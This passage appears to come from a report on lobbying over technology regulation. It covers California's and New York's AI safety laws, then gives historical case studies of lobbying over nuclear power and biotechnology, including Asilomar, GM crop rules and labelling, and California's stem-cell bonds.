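State laws have provided little public money either. SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but only if the legislature funds it separately. In New York, the large developers that the state's new office oversees will pay fees towards its costs. This makes the office less exposed to budget cuts, but it will depend on money from the companies it regulates.

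### Judging influence from drafts

Drafts of a bill are most useful for judging the influence of lobbying when someone has stated why the text changed. SB 53 had an audit requirement in July but not in September, and the committee's staff attributed the change to opponents. Hochul's version of the RAISE Act closely copied a law that industry had already softened. Together, these are strong evidence that industry opposition weakened both laws.

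How much industry weakened the bills depends on the starting point. SB 53 gave safety groups less than SB 1047 would have, but more than they would have had with no law at all. Sponsors also know they will have to compromise and may put in clauses they expect to lose, so counting every deleted clause as a win for industry would exaggerate its power. It would also be wrong to count every signed bill as a win for its sponsors, as Bores and Gounardes came close to doing when they announced the RAISE Act without mentioning that they had agreed to rewrite it.

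Famous fights are also an unrepresentative sample. A legislator who expects a hard fight may never introduce a bill, and no list of case studies will include that missing bill. Most lists will also leave out a sentence that a lobbyist quietly got into a spending bill, though it may matter more than a law that made the news.

A better method would compare clauses within the same bill. A researcher could use letters to legislators to list every clause that industry opposed, then check whether those clauses were removed more often than the rest. The list would have to include the clauses that survived industry's opposition. In September 2025, for example, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies also objected to SB 53's whistleblower protections and called its $1 million fine excessive, but Newsom signed the bill with both still in it.

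## The history of lobbying over nuclear power

The closest precedent for AI researchers lobbying over AI is physicists' campaign in 1945 and 1946 over who would control atomic energy. Nuclear power later gained a commercial lobby and mass opposition, so its history also shows what can happen once companies and the public get involved.

### The atomic scientists

On 3 October 1945, eight weeks after Hiroshima, President Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which War Department lawyers had started work on before the bombing. The bill would have put atomic energy under a commission that military officers could run, and made disclosing atomic information punishable by years in prison. Representative Andrew May, its sponsor in the House, allowed one day of hearings, mostly for witnesses who supported the bill.

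The opposition came mainly from scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Three of the most famous scientists, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, found the bill acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. By the end of October, scientists at the four main sites of the bomb project had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week, according to Daniel Garisto's account for the American Physical Society. In November they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation among their allies.

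May agreed to a second day of hearings, and Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. A new Senate committee spent most of November and December learning physics, with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser. Hall and Deardorff call this kind of help a legislative subsidy. The scientists gave it to a willing ally, Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut who wanted an issue of his own. The bill he introduced on 20 December gave control to civilians and favoured open research.

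In February 1946, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press. According to *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013), Groves was not very worried about the ring, but the leak badly damaged the scientists' campaign against secrecy. Congress added restrictions to McMahon's bill that spring and summer, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

| What the scientists wanted | What they got |
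|---|---|
| Civilian control | A five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with a military liaison committee |
| Freedom to share research | A broad category of secrets called "restricted data", FBI checks on anyone with access, and a maximum penalty of death |
| International control of atomic weapons | No agreement with the Soviet Union |

The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill* reported that Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied Congress that July, called the result "terrible but not as bad as it might have been".

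The campaign probably did change the law. The protests led directly to the second hearing, and McMahon's first draft closely matched the scientists' demands. But Truman's adviser John Snyder also listed faults in the May-Johnson bill, so the president might have dropped it even under less pressure.

AI researchers face a harder task than the atomic scientists did in one respect. In 1945 the government owned all nuclear technology, and no company stood to lose sales if the scientists won. Business interests later helped loosen the secrecy rules that the scientists had failed to stop. In 1953 companies told Congress that they couldn't develop nuclear power without access to technical data, and a new law the next year largely addressed their complaint.

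### A government in search of an industry

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors. It also made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a panel of senators and representatives that handled all atomic legislation, gave the promotional work powerful support. Companies interested in the technology had already formed a trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, in 1953, according to Standards Portal.

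In the 1950s the government was keener on nuclear power than most of the companies were, so this was not the usual kind of regulatory capture. Officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would build civilian reactors first, and one AEC commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race". Utilities saw high costs and no early profit. President Eisenhower doubted that they would take part without large subsidies, according to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986). The AEC therefore offered to do research in its own laboratories and to waive for seven years its charges for the use of government fuel.

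In 1956, Democrats on the Joint Committee proposed that the government build six pilot plants itself, but the bill narrowly failed. Private utilities had long fought government-owned power companies, so the threat of government plants gave them another reason to build their own.

The AEC's eagerness soon affected its judgment on safety. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts found too little evidence that the reactor would be safe there. While the AEC was still considering the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC then approved the permit by three votes to one, and refused to give Michigan's governor the experts' report.

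Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the decision less to corruption than to what the commissioners could measure. The commissioners could see progress in a reactor under construction, but safety was a matter of opinion that later research might settle. Although Walker and Wellock worked for the AEC's successor, they are fairly hard on the AEC. Labour unions challenged the permit in court, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

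### The Price-Anderson Act

The industry's most urgent request was for insurance. Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other American industry, but a bad accident could cost far more. Consolidated Edison said it wouldn't load fuel into its plant near New York City until this was resolved, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant near Chicago.

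Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the Act, the government would pay up to $500 million in damages beyond the private $60 million, and the companies would owe nothing above $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily, to avoid handing the industry a "blank check". An AEC study that year estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. The promised $560 million would cover only 8% of that, and Congress could vote for more but didn't have to.

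The subsidy is easy to miss because the government paid nothing unless there was an accident. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing $7 billion in damage, fair insurance against that accident would cost $70,000 a year. The private policy would cover $600 of that, and the government's promise would cover $5,000. People living near the reactor would bear the other $64,400 of risk without compensation.

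On these invented odds, the subsidy is small compared with the cost of a reactor. Its main value was that it removed a risk that could bankrupt a company. Congress later required reactor owners to pay into a shared fund if a serious accident occurs, which replaced most of the government's promise. PolicyRisk puts the present limit at about $14 billion.

In return for the Act, the industry had to accept more public scrutiny. Anderson was angry about the Detroit permit, so he attached reforms that the AEC disliked but accepted for the sake of the insurance. The reforms made the expert panel's reports public and required a public hearing for every reactor application, and opponents used those hearings for decades.

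Few people objected to nuclear plants at first. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but attract other customers. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965 and 31 in 1967.

### Courts, states and hearing rooms

Opposition to nuclear power grew out of an argument about weapons. In the late 1950s, fallout from bomb tests made people worry about radiation, and some began to worry about reactors too. By 1964, local protests had helped stop plans for one plant in the middle of New York City and another near the San Andreas fault in California. Later in the decade, biologists and anglers objected that power plants were releasing warm water into rivers. The AEC replied, correctly, that it had legal authority only over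 radiation, but this response turned many environmentalists against nuclear power, which they had seen as a clean alternative to coal.

Experts also lobbied against the AEC, as they had against the May-Johnson bill. Scientists and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology formed the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) in 1969 to protest against the misuse of technology. The group soon took up a weakness in reactor safety. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it can melt if a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. By 1967 an AEC task force had concluded that the molten fuel might then break out of the containment building, so safety depended on an emergency system that would pump in more water.

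Researchers in Idaho tested the idea in 1970 and 1971 on a model core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break and never reached the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that the emergency systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee, and hastily issued temporary rules. UCS attacked the rules, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. The hearings that followed lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. They led to small but important changes in the rules, but their greater effect was to damage the AEC's reputation.

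Opponents won a bigger victory in court. A law that took effect in 1970 required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC planned to rely on other agencies' assessments, and to consider environmental issues at a licensing hearing only if somebody raised them. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC then had to review the environmental effects of each plant itself, including plants that were nearly ready to open.

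In November 1974 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader brought scattered local groups together at a Washington conference called Critical Mass, which grew into a permanent campaign against nuclear power. These groups could intervene in licensing hearings and question witnesses for the company seeking the license under oath. This gave small groups an inexpensive way to influence billion-dollar projects. Congress had provided for it in the same law that insured the industry.

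Congress broke up the AEC that same year. Critics supported the breakup because they didn't trust an agency that promoted nuclear power to regulate it, while President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, supported it because he wanted an agency that would license reactors faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and another agency took over research and promotion. The Joint Committee lost its powers in 1977. Baumgartner and Jones based their theory of policy monopolies partly on this collapse.

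*Uranium Triangle* (2022), a statistical study of the break-up, found that reactors whose operating licences took 10% longer to review went on to have about 4% fewer reportable safety events a month. The result held when the study controlled for many other differences between reactors. Reviewers may have used the extra time to find problems they would otherwise have missed. But plants with more cautious owners may also have had longer reviews, and controls cannot fully rule this out.

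State governments were harder to win over than the courts. In 1976 opponents of nuclear power put measures to restrict it on the ballot in seven states and lost in all of them. California's voters rejected theirs by about two to one. Shortly before that vote, state legislators who hoped to prevent something stricter passed a milder law, which banned new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. This gave the campaign much of what it wanted. The federal government still hasn't approved a disposal method, and California has not licensed a new reactor since.

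California's law also survived a challenge claiming that federal law preempted it. Minnesota had earlier tried to set its own radiation limits, at about 3% of what the AEC allowed, and the courts struck them down because only the federal government could regulate radiation safety. California defended its ban on economic grounds, arguing that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might become an expensive burden. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1983. A federal law that cancelled state AI safety rules could leave states similar openings, since they would probably still control land use and electricity prices.

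The Clamshell Alliance, a coalition of local groups opposed to the nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, occupied the site in 1977, and police arrested 1,414 people. Opponents' lawyers also fought the plant's licence in hearings and courts. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the governor of neighbouring Massachusetts refused to help write an evacuation plan, which the NRC required for every plant. The NRC changed its rules so that a utility could write the plan itself, and Seabrook got its licence in 1990, two years after its main owner went bankrupt. New York State used the same tactic against the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the utility agreed never to operate the plant commercially in return for concessions from the state.

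### Why the orders stopped

American utilities ordered a record 41 reactors in 1973, four in 1975, and none after 1978. They eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1974. The dates suggest that opponents of nuclear power were not the main cause of this decline, though they often take credit for it and supporters of nuclear power often blame them.

Orders for new nuclear plants had already fallen by 90% between 1973 and 1975, before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a valve there stuck open and the operators misread what was happening, so about half of one reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped. Afterwards, for the first time in one survey, more people opposed building new plants than favoured it. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl probably helped keep orders at zero.

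Weaker demand fits the timing much better. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year. It stopped growing in 1974, after the oil embargo, and then grew much more slowly than before. Utilities now had more plants on order than they needed. They cancelled or postponed coal plants as well as nuclear ones, which protests against nuclear power can't explain.

Costs are the hardest cause to separate from the opposition. The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts cost about $39 million and received its licence in 1960. Seabrook cost over $6 billion, which was 23 times as much per unit of capacity, or about five times as much after allowing for general inflation. Its owners waited 17 years between applying for a construction permit and getting an operating licence, while interest on their loans built up. Opponents caused some of the delay and also pressed for safety features and environmental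 protection that cost money.

But the industry caused much of its own trouble. Manufacturers went from reactors of 200 megawatts or less to designs of 800 to 1,100 megawatts before they had experience running anything in between. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory caseload grew sevenfold while its staff grew by half. The average wait for a construction permit had risen from about a year to more than 18 months by 1970, before the Calvert Cliffs ruling. High interest rates then made every delay more expensive.

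The opposition therefore probably did little to cause the sudden fall in orders. It had more influence on which half-built plants were finished, how much they cost, and whether any utility was willing to order another.

### Four countries, one technology

Other countries had the same oil shock and similar protests, but their nuclear programmes turned out very differently. Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany to find out why. Kitschelt sorted them by how easily outsiders could influence policy and how well the state could carry out its policies.

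| | State could carry out its policy | State struggled to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to outsiders** | Sweden | United States |
| **Closed to outsiders** | France | West Germany |

The openness of a country's political system mainly affected opponents' tactics. Swedish and American opponents could lobby, sue, intervene in hearings or campaign for a referendum. French and West German opponents had few of these options, so they relied more on demonstrations and site occupations.

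The state's strength mattered more to the outcome. France had a national utility, a central government committed to reactors, and few ways for local groups to block them. It kept building despite large protests, and by 1990 it got about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. In Sweden, the parties competed over the issue, and after a referendum in 1980 the country limited the programme to 12 reactors. In the United States and West Germany, opponents could delay plants through courts and local governments but couldn't change national policy, which led to an expensive stalemate.

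France's nuclear program is the best evidence that protest alone doesn't stop a technology. It is weaker evidence about whether protest raises costs, because the French state utility could borrow cheaply and build the same design many times. American companies would have lacked those advantages even without protesters.

Kitschelt compared four countries, one for each of his four categories, so any other difference between them might explain the results. Felix Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* later examined 18 wealthy countries up to the Chernobyl accident. It found that institutions still mattered, but so did public opinion, divisions among political leaders, and whether the movement's goal was realistic. Which of these mattered most depended on what the movement was asking for. Tactics that help AI safety groups delay a data centre may therefore not help them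 win a licensing law.

### The recovery

In 1994 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) formed from several nuclear trade bodies that had separately handled lobbying, publicity, technical rules and nuclear fuel. It represented an industry that was no longer expanding, and it concentrated on making existing plants cheaper to run. That year it published a report in which consultants called the NRC's approach "negative and punitive" and a threat to the industry.

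The NRC was already considering more flexible rules, which would set a safety goal and let companies choose how to meet it. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, a strong supporter of nuclear power, threatened to cut the agency's budget by about a third unless it reformed faster. The NRC soon replaced its system for inspecting and rating plants. The break-up of 1974 had freed the regulator from the duty to promote nuclear power, but Congress still controlled its budget.

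Lobbying for new reactors won generous federal support, but few were built. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 offered loan guarantees for up to 80% of a project's cost, a tax credit for power from new reactors, and up to $2 billion to compensate the first six reactors for regulatory delays. Companies applied to build more than two dozen. Then natural gas became cheap, demand for electricity stayed flat, and the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan revived safety fears. Only two of those reactors have entered service, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. Together they cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Opponents contributed much less to these failures than to those of the 1970s.

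Newer nonprofits have given the industry allies who care mainly about climate change. The entrepreneur Jay Faison founded ClearPath to promote clean energy to conservatives, which fits Walker's account of rich patrons who take early risks. Two employees of California's Diablo Canyon plant started Mothers for Nuclear in April 2016, two months before the plant's owner announced an agreement to close it. Their group shows that employees can campaign for their industry as well as against it. In 2022 the state legislature voted to keep the plant open. Campaigners had helped make that position respectable among Democrats, but the governor also feared blackouts.

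The ADVANCE Act of 2024 passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2. It cut fees for companies applying to build advanced reactors, and it told the NRC to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 went much further, ordering the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application. The following month Trump dismissed one of the commissioners. Nuclear News' *The transformation of the NRC* judged that 2025 changed the agency more than any year in the previous four decades. By 2026 the NRC had a full set of commissioners again and was issuing new rules.

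These measures undo part of the 1974 reform, because the regulator must again weigh the industry's growth against its hazards. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, found that the changes had made the NRC more efficient, but warned that badly targeted ones could undermine public confidence. The AEC's history supports this warning, since the agency lost the public's trust long before any American reactor had a major accident.

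AI companies have given the nuclear industry customers who urgently need more electricity, which it lacked in 2005. These companies hope to get between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power from nuclear energy by 2028, according to Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large AI companies. The upper figure is about half the combined capacity of all reactors now running in the United States. Vogtle took more than a decade to build, so very little of the new power could come from large new reactors by 2028.

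Reopening old plants is quicker than building new ones. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor had closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and the deal would let its owner afford to restart it.

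## The history of lobbying over biotechnology

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop some of their own experiments, which the atomic scientists had never done. Three lobbying fights over biotechnology followed, with very different results. Biologists kept Congress from regulating their laboratories. Seed companies won lenient rules for genetically modified crops in the United States but failed to win them in most of Europe. Patients and scientists persuaded Californians to borrow $8.5 billion, mostly for stem-cell research.

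### A pause without a law

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting and joining genes from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object. According to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Berg asked others for their views and postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson directed the NIH, the federal medical research agency, during the controversy that followed.

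By 1973 a new enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different species. The 1974 appeal, which Berg organised, asked scientists to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The signatories also wanted the NIH to set up an advisory committee and scientists to hold an international conference, but they did not ask for a law.

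About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Berg had chosen the guests himself. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists couldn't regulate the work wisely on their own, but the conference never formally discussed it. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they might be liable for accidents and that the secretary of labor might set their rules. Fredrickson recalls that this made them more determined to set the rules themselves.

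They voted the next day, with only four or five against, to resume most of the work in secure laboratories and with weakened organisms. The new NIH committee adopted their statement as interim rules a day later. Full guidelines followed in 1976, but they applied only to researchers with government grants, so companies were free to ignore them.

### Cambridge and Congress

Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted to ban recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein," he said, as quoted in Time's *Doomsday*. Berg (1976) wrote to the city council that July as a pioneer of the method and one of the first scientists to worry about it, and promised far-reaching benefits. The council imposed a three-month moratorium anyway and later extended it by four months.

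Meanwhile, a review board of ordinary citizens studied the risks closely and reached nearly the same conclusion as the experts. It recommended letting the work go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's, and the council agreed in February 1977. Harvard's biologists still resented the delay, and some said it had kept them from making a discovery that researchers at the University of California made that spring.

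Many biologists then asked Congress for a uniform national standard, to stop other towns from writing their own. But they did not want Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, which would have created a national commission of 11 members, six of them non-biologists, to license and inspect laboratories. Scientists who broke the rules could have been fined up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

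Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University, helped assemble more than two dozen scientific groups to oppose the bill. They included the American Society for Microbiology and the Association of American Medical Colleges. Halvorson complained that the bill gave laypeople too much authority and that the Senate's report dwelt too much on the hazards. But Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that the coalition found a House version largely acceptable, because that bill left the rules to the health department and gave researchers a large share of the seats on local committees.

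Harvard lobbied hardest for a clause that would override local rules. Harvard and two other universities formed a loose group called Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a representative who later registered as a lobbyist. The chairman of the House committee asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. Congressional staff found mistakes in the draft and wrote another, but one aide called the result "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form", according to Chira's article *Playing to Win* in Harvard's student newspaper.

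Kennedy thought local governments should be able to set stricter rules than the federal ones. A White House official also hesitated to override Cambridge, which seemed to have found a workable compromise. In June 1978, aides predicted that the Senate bill would fail unless it overrode local rules to some extent, according to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*. Congress never passed any of the bills. The NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, and companies followed them voluntarily.

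### Why the experts changed sides

In September 1977 Berg drafted a joint letter against the Senate bill and a House bill. It called the scientists' original worry, that altered *E. coli* would spread new genes into the environment, "premature, and probably, unwarranted". By 1979 he opposed any federal, state or local law on the research.

The obvious explanation is that the evidence had changed. Specialists in infectious disease had concluded by 1977 that K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most of the experiments, couldn't settle in a healthy human gut and was very unlikely to become dangerous. Three years of experiments had also shown no sign of harm. These were good reasons to relax, but Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, noted that the NIH had no programme for measuring the risks, so some of the confidence rested on the lack of harm so far.

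However, new evidence doesn't explain the pattern of lobbying very well. If the scientists had only decided that the work was safe, they should have disliked every bill about equally. But in 1977 many of them accepted a federal law that would protect them from city councils, and fought one that would put non-biologists in charge. They seem to have cared at least as much about who would control the research as about how strict the rules were.

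One of Berg's alternative endings to the letter fits this reading. It would have extended the health department's existing powers so that everyone, including companies, had to follow the NIH guidelines (Berg (1977), in *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation*), which scientists had largely written.

Money is a third possible reason. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher 1977), an article in the magazine of Science for the People, reported that molecular biologists were giving briefings on Wall Street by 1977. Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory had isolated the enzyme, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright stresses such financial interests and notes that the science was uncertain enough to support more than one policy. But most of the scientists in Halvorson's coalition had no company to protect, although they did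 have research that rivals elsewhere might finish first.

The change was also smaller than it looks, because the scientists had wanted to govern themselves from the start. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, had warned at Asilomar that the proposed safeguards might become legislation. In 1977, Berg used insider tactics, telling a colleague that if they could get a National Academy of Sciences committee to oppose legislation, the matter might end without any public statement (Berg (1977)).

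Burke Zimmerman, a congressional staff member who worked on the bills, thought some scientists had misunderstood them and assumed that any federal role would mean repression (Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*). That may be true of the scientists who first heard about the bills from outraged colleagues, but it doesn't describe Berg or Halvorson, who objected to particular provisions.

In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee set the research back by two or three years at most. Walters, who served on the committee, thinks the delay was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1975. He also notes that some of Asilomar's organisers were trying by 1980 to make the remaining rules voluntary.

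### Seed companies and the American rules

The commercial lobby formed slowly. Larger companies joined the Industrial Biotechnology Association, and smaller ones joined the Association of Biotechnology Companies. The two merged in 1993 to form the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), which represented both drug developers and seed companies. By then the main American rules were in place.

In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the work among existing agencies. The FDA would handle food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture plants that might become pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides. The framework's main idea was that regulators should judge a product by what it does rather than how it was made. Genetically modified (GM) crops therefore needed no new law, and Congress never had to vote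 on them.

Monsanto, the leading company in the field, wanted to be regulated. The New York Times reported in 2001 that four of its executives had visited Vice President George Bush in late 1986 to ask for federal rules on GM food, before the company had any to sell. They hoped that government approval would reassure the public. The White House had published its framework for regulating biotechnology months before the meeting, so the meeting doesn't show that Monsanto wrote the framework, as people sometimes claim. Monsanto may have lobbied for it earlier.

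Monsanto's request resembles Peltzman's milder version of capture, because a rule that reassured consumers would also help the company best able to comply with it. In 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat most GM food like any other food and let companies choose whether to consult it.

### The campaign in Europe

The European Community took the opposite approach in 1990, requiring special approval for any genetically modified organism because of how it was made. For several years hardly anyone outside a few activist groups and Green parties took much interest.

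That changed quickly after 1996, as Charlie Harrison describes in *Go Mobilize* (2023). *Go Mobilize* draws on 70 to 80 hours of reading about GM crops and a survey of six historians. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. The first American GM soya reached European ports that year, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Newspapers became much more hostile to GM food, although neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had anything to do with it. Between 1996 and 1999 the share of people opposed to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France, and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

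Mad cow disease probably helped the campaign, but these changes weren't largest where the disease was most common. Britain had by far the most cases, while Greece, where opposition rose most, didn't find its first until 2001. Greeks may have lost trust in food regulators because of events in Britain, or the local press and campaigns may have mattered more.

Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and smaller groups blocked ships, leafleted shoppers and destroyed experimental crops. They often destroyed the crops at night and without telling the press, because their aim was to make trials too expensive. Security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to test crops they couldn't sell.

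Supermarkets were the biotechnology industry's weak point. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other big European chains had done the same by spring 1999. Shoppers lost little, since GM soya made food only slightly cheaper. Monsanto spent $5 million on a European advertising campaign in 1998, but opposition kept rising.

Several countries had already banned crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. *Go Mobilize* dates the resulting moratorium from 1999 to 2002, but the EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. Even now European farmers grow very little GM maize and no other GM crop, though Europe imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed. The campaign therefore kept GM crops out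 of European fields and off labels in shops more successfully than it kept them out of the food chain.

### The fight over labels

American campaigners turned to labelling, which polled well and could be put directly to voters. California's Proposition 37 of 2012 would have required labels on most GM food sold in shops. Its opponents spent about $46 million, including about $8 million from Monsanto, while its supporters spent about $9 million.

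Support for the measure fell from 61% in a September poll to 44% in late October, as advertisements warned of higher grocery bills. It lost by 51.4% to 48.6%. The advertising probably had some effect, but ballot measures often lose support as voters hear the arguments against them. Many newspapers also criticised the measure's drafting. With a margin that small, any of these could have decided the result.

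A similar measure in Washington State lost the following year. The Grocery Manufacturers Association gave the opponents $11 million, which it had collected from companies such as PepsiCo and Nestlé without disclosing their names. The state sued, and its courts eventually upheld an $18 million fine.

The campaigners did better in legislatures. Connecticut and Maine passed labelling laws that would take effect only if enough other states did the same. In May 2014 Vermont passed one without that condition, due to take effect in July 2016. The industry failed to persuade a federal judge to suspend it. Large companies such as General Mills then began labelling food nationwide, because separate packaging for a state of about 625,000 people was too much trouble.

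The industry asked Congress to override Vermont's labelling law. In July 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 for a bill that would have replaced state labelling laws with a voluntary system, but it stalled in the Senate in March 2016. A new version required disclosure but let companies provide it through a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone. The Senate passed this version by 63 votes to 30, and President Obama signed it on 29 July, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect.

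The campaigners could fairly say they had won a national labeling requirement that no federal agency had been willing to impose. But the new law had no fines, and it did not guarantee the plain words on the packet that Vermont's campaigners had asked for. The rules that followed also exempted many refined sugars and oils in which no altered DNA was detectable. The episode suggests that preemption is easier to pass when its opponents get something in return, even if what they get is weaker than the law it cancels.

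### Stem cells and public money

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, so researchers hoped to use them to replace tissue lost to disease or injury. Collecting them usually destroys a human embryo a few days old. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed.

Patients' organisations, universities and scientific societies formed the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research to get the limits lifted. Their best advocates were people with an illness or a family member who had one, such as the actors Christopher Reeve and Michael J. Fox. Catholic bishops and anti-abortion groups led the opposition. The coalition won majorities in both houses of Congress for a bill to lift the limits, but Bush vetoed it in July 2006 and vetoed a similar bill in 2007.

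By then some of the same people had bypassed the federal government. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes, led the campaign for California's Proposition 71 in 2004. The measure authorised $3 billion in state bonds for stem-cell research and gave scientists a constitutional right to conduct it. Klein gave about $3 million himself, which makes him a good example of the rich patrons Walker described. The Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, also supported the campaign.

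| Ballot measure | Spent for | Spent against | Vote in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 71 (California, 2004): stem-cell bonds | About $35 million | Under $1 million | 59% |
| Proposition 37 (California, 2012): GM labels | About $9 million | About $46 million | 48.6% |
| Initiative 522 (Washington, 2013): GM labels | About $8 million | About $22 million | 48.9% |
| Proposition 14 (California, 2020): more stem-cell bonds | Roughly $20 million | Almost nothing | 51% |

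The side that spent more won every time, but the campaigns differed in more than spending. Companies expected GM labels to cost them sales, so they paid to defeat the labeling measures. The cost of the stem-cell bonds was spread across millions of taxpayers, which makes them closer to Wilson's client politics, though the patients were unusually sympathetic clients. Proposition 14 nearly lost even though it faced no serious opposition, which suggests that spending had a limited effect on voters.

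Proposition 71 also created the agency that would spend the bonds, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine. Its board had 29 members, drawn from universities, research institutes, companies and patients' advocates, and Klein became its first chairman. The legislature couldn't change the rules for three years, and after that it needed a 70% vote in each house. These limits protected the research from hostile politicians, but they also made it hard for supportive legislators to fix mistakes.

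One problem was that universities with seats on the board were also applying for the agency's grants. Members couldn't vote on grants to their own institutions, but they could vote on funding priorities and on grants to others. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the federal government on health, recommended a board with a majority of independent members. The agency kept its board but barred members from voting on grants if their institutions were eligible for them.

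Lawsuits by opponents delayed the bonds until 2007. In 2009 President Obama lifted Bush's limits, which removed the original argument for a state programme. Klein and a few other donors still paid for another campaign in 2020. Proposition 14 provided $5.5 billion, reserved $1.5 billion of it for diseases of the brain and nervous system, and enlarged the board to 35 members. The state's analysts expected it to cost taxpayers about $7.8 billion with interest.

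Life-extension groups have never won anything on this scale. The stem-cell campaign asked voters to help people with diabetes, Parkinson's disease and spinal injuries. Its advertisements raised hopes of cures, most of which the agency had not delivered by 2020. But the money did build laboratories and pay for clinical trials, as the campaign had also promised.

### Why Europe and America wrote different rules

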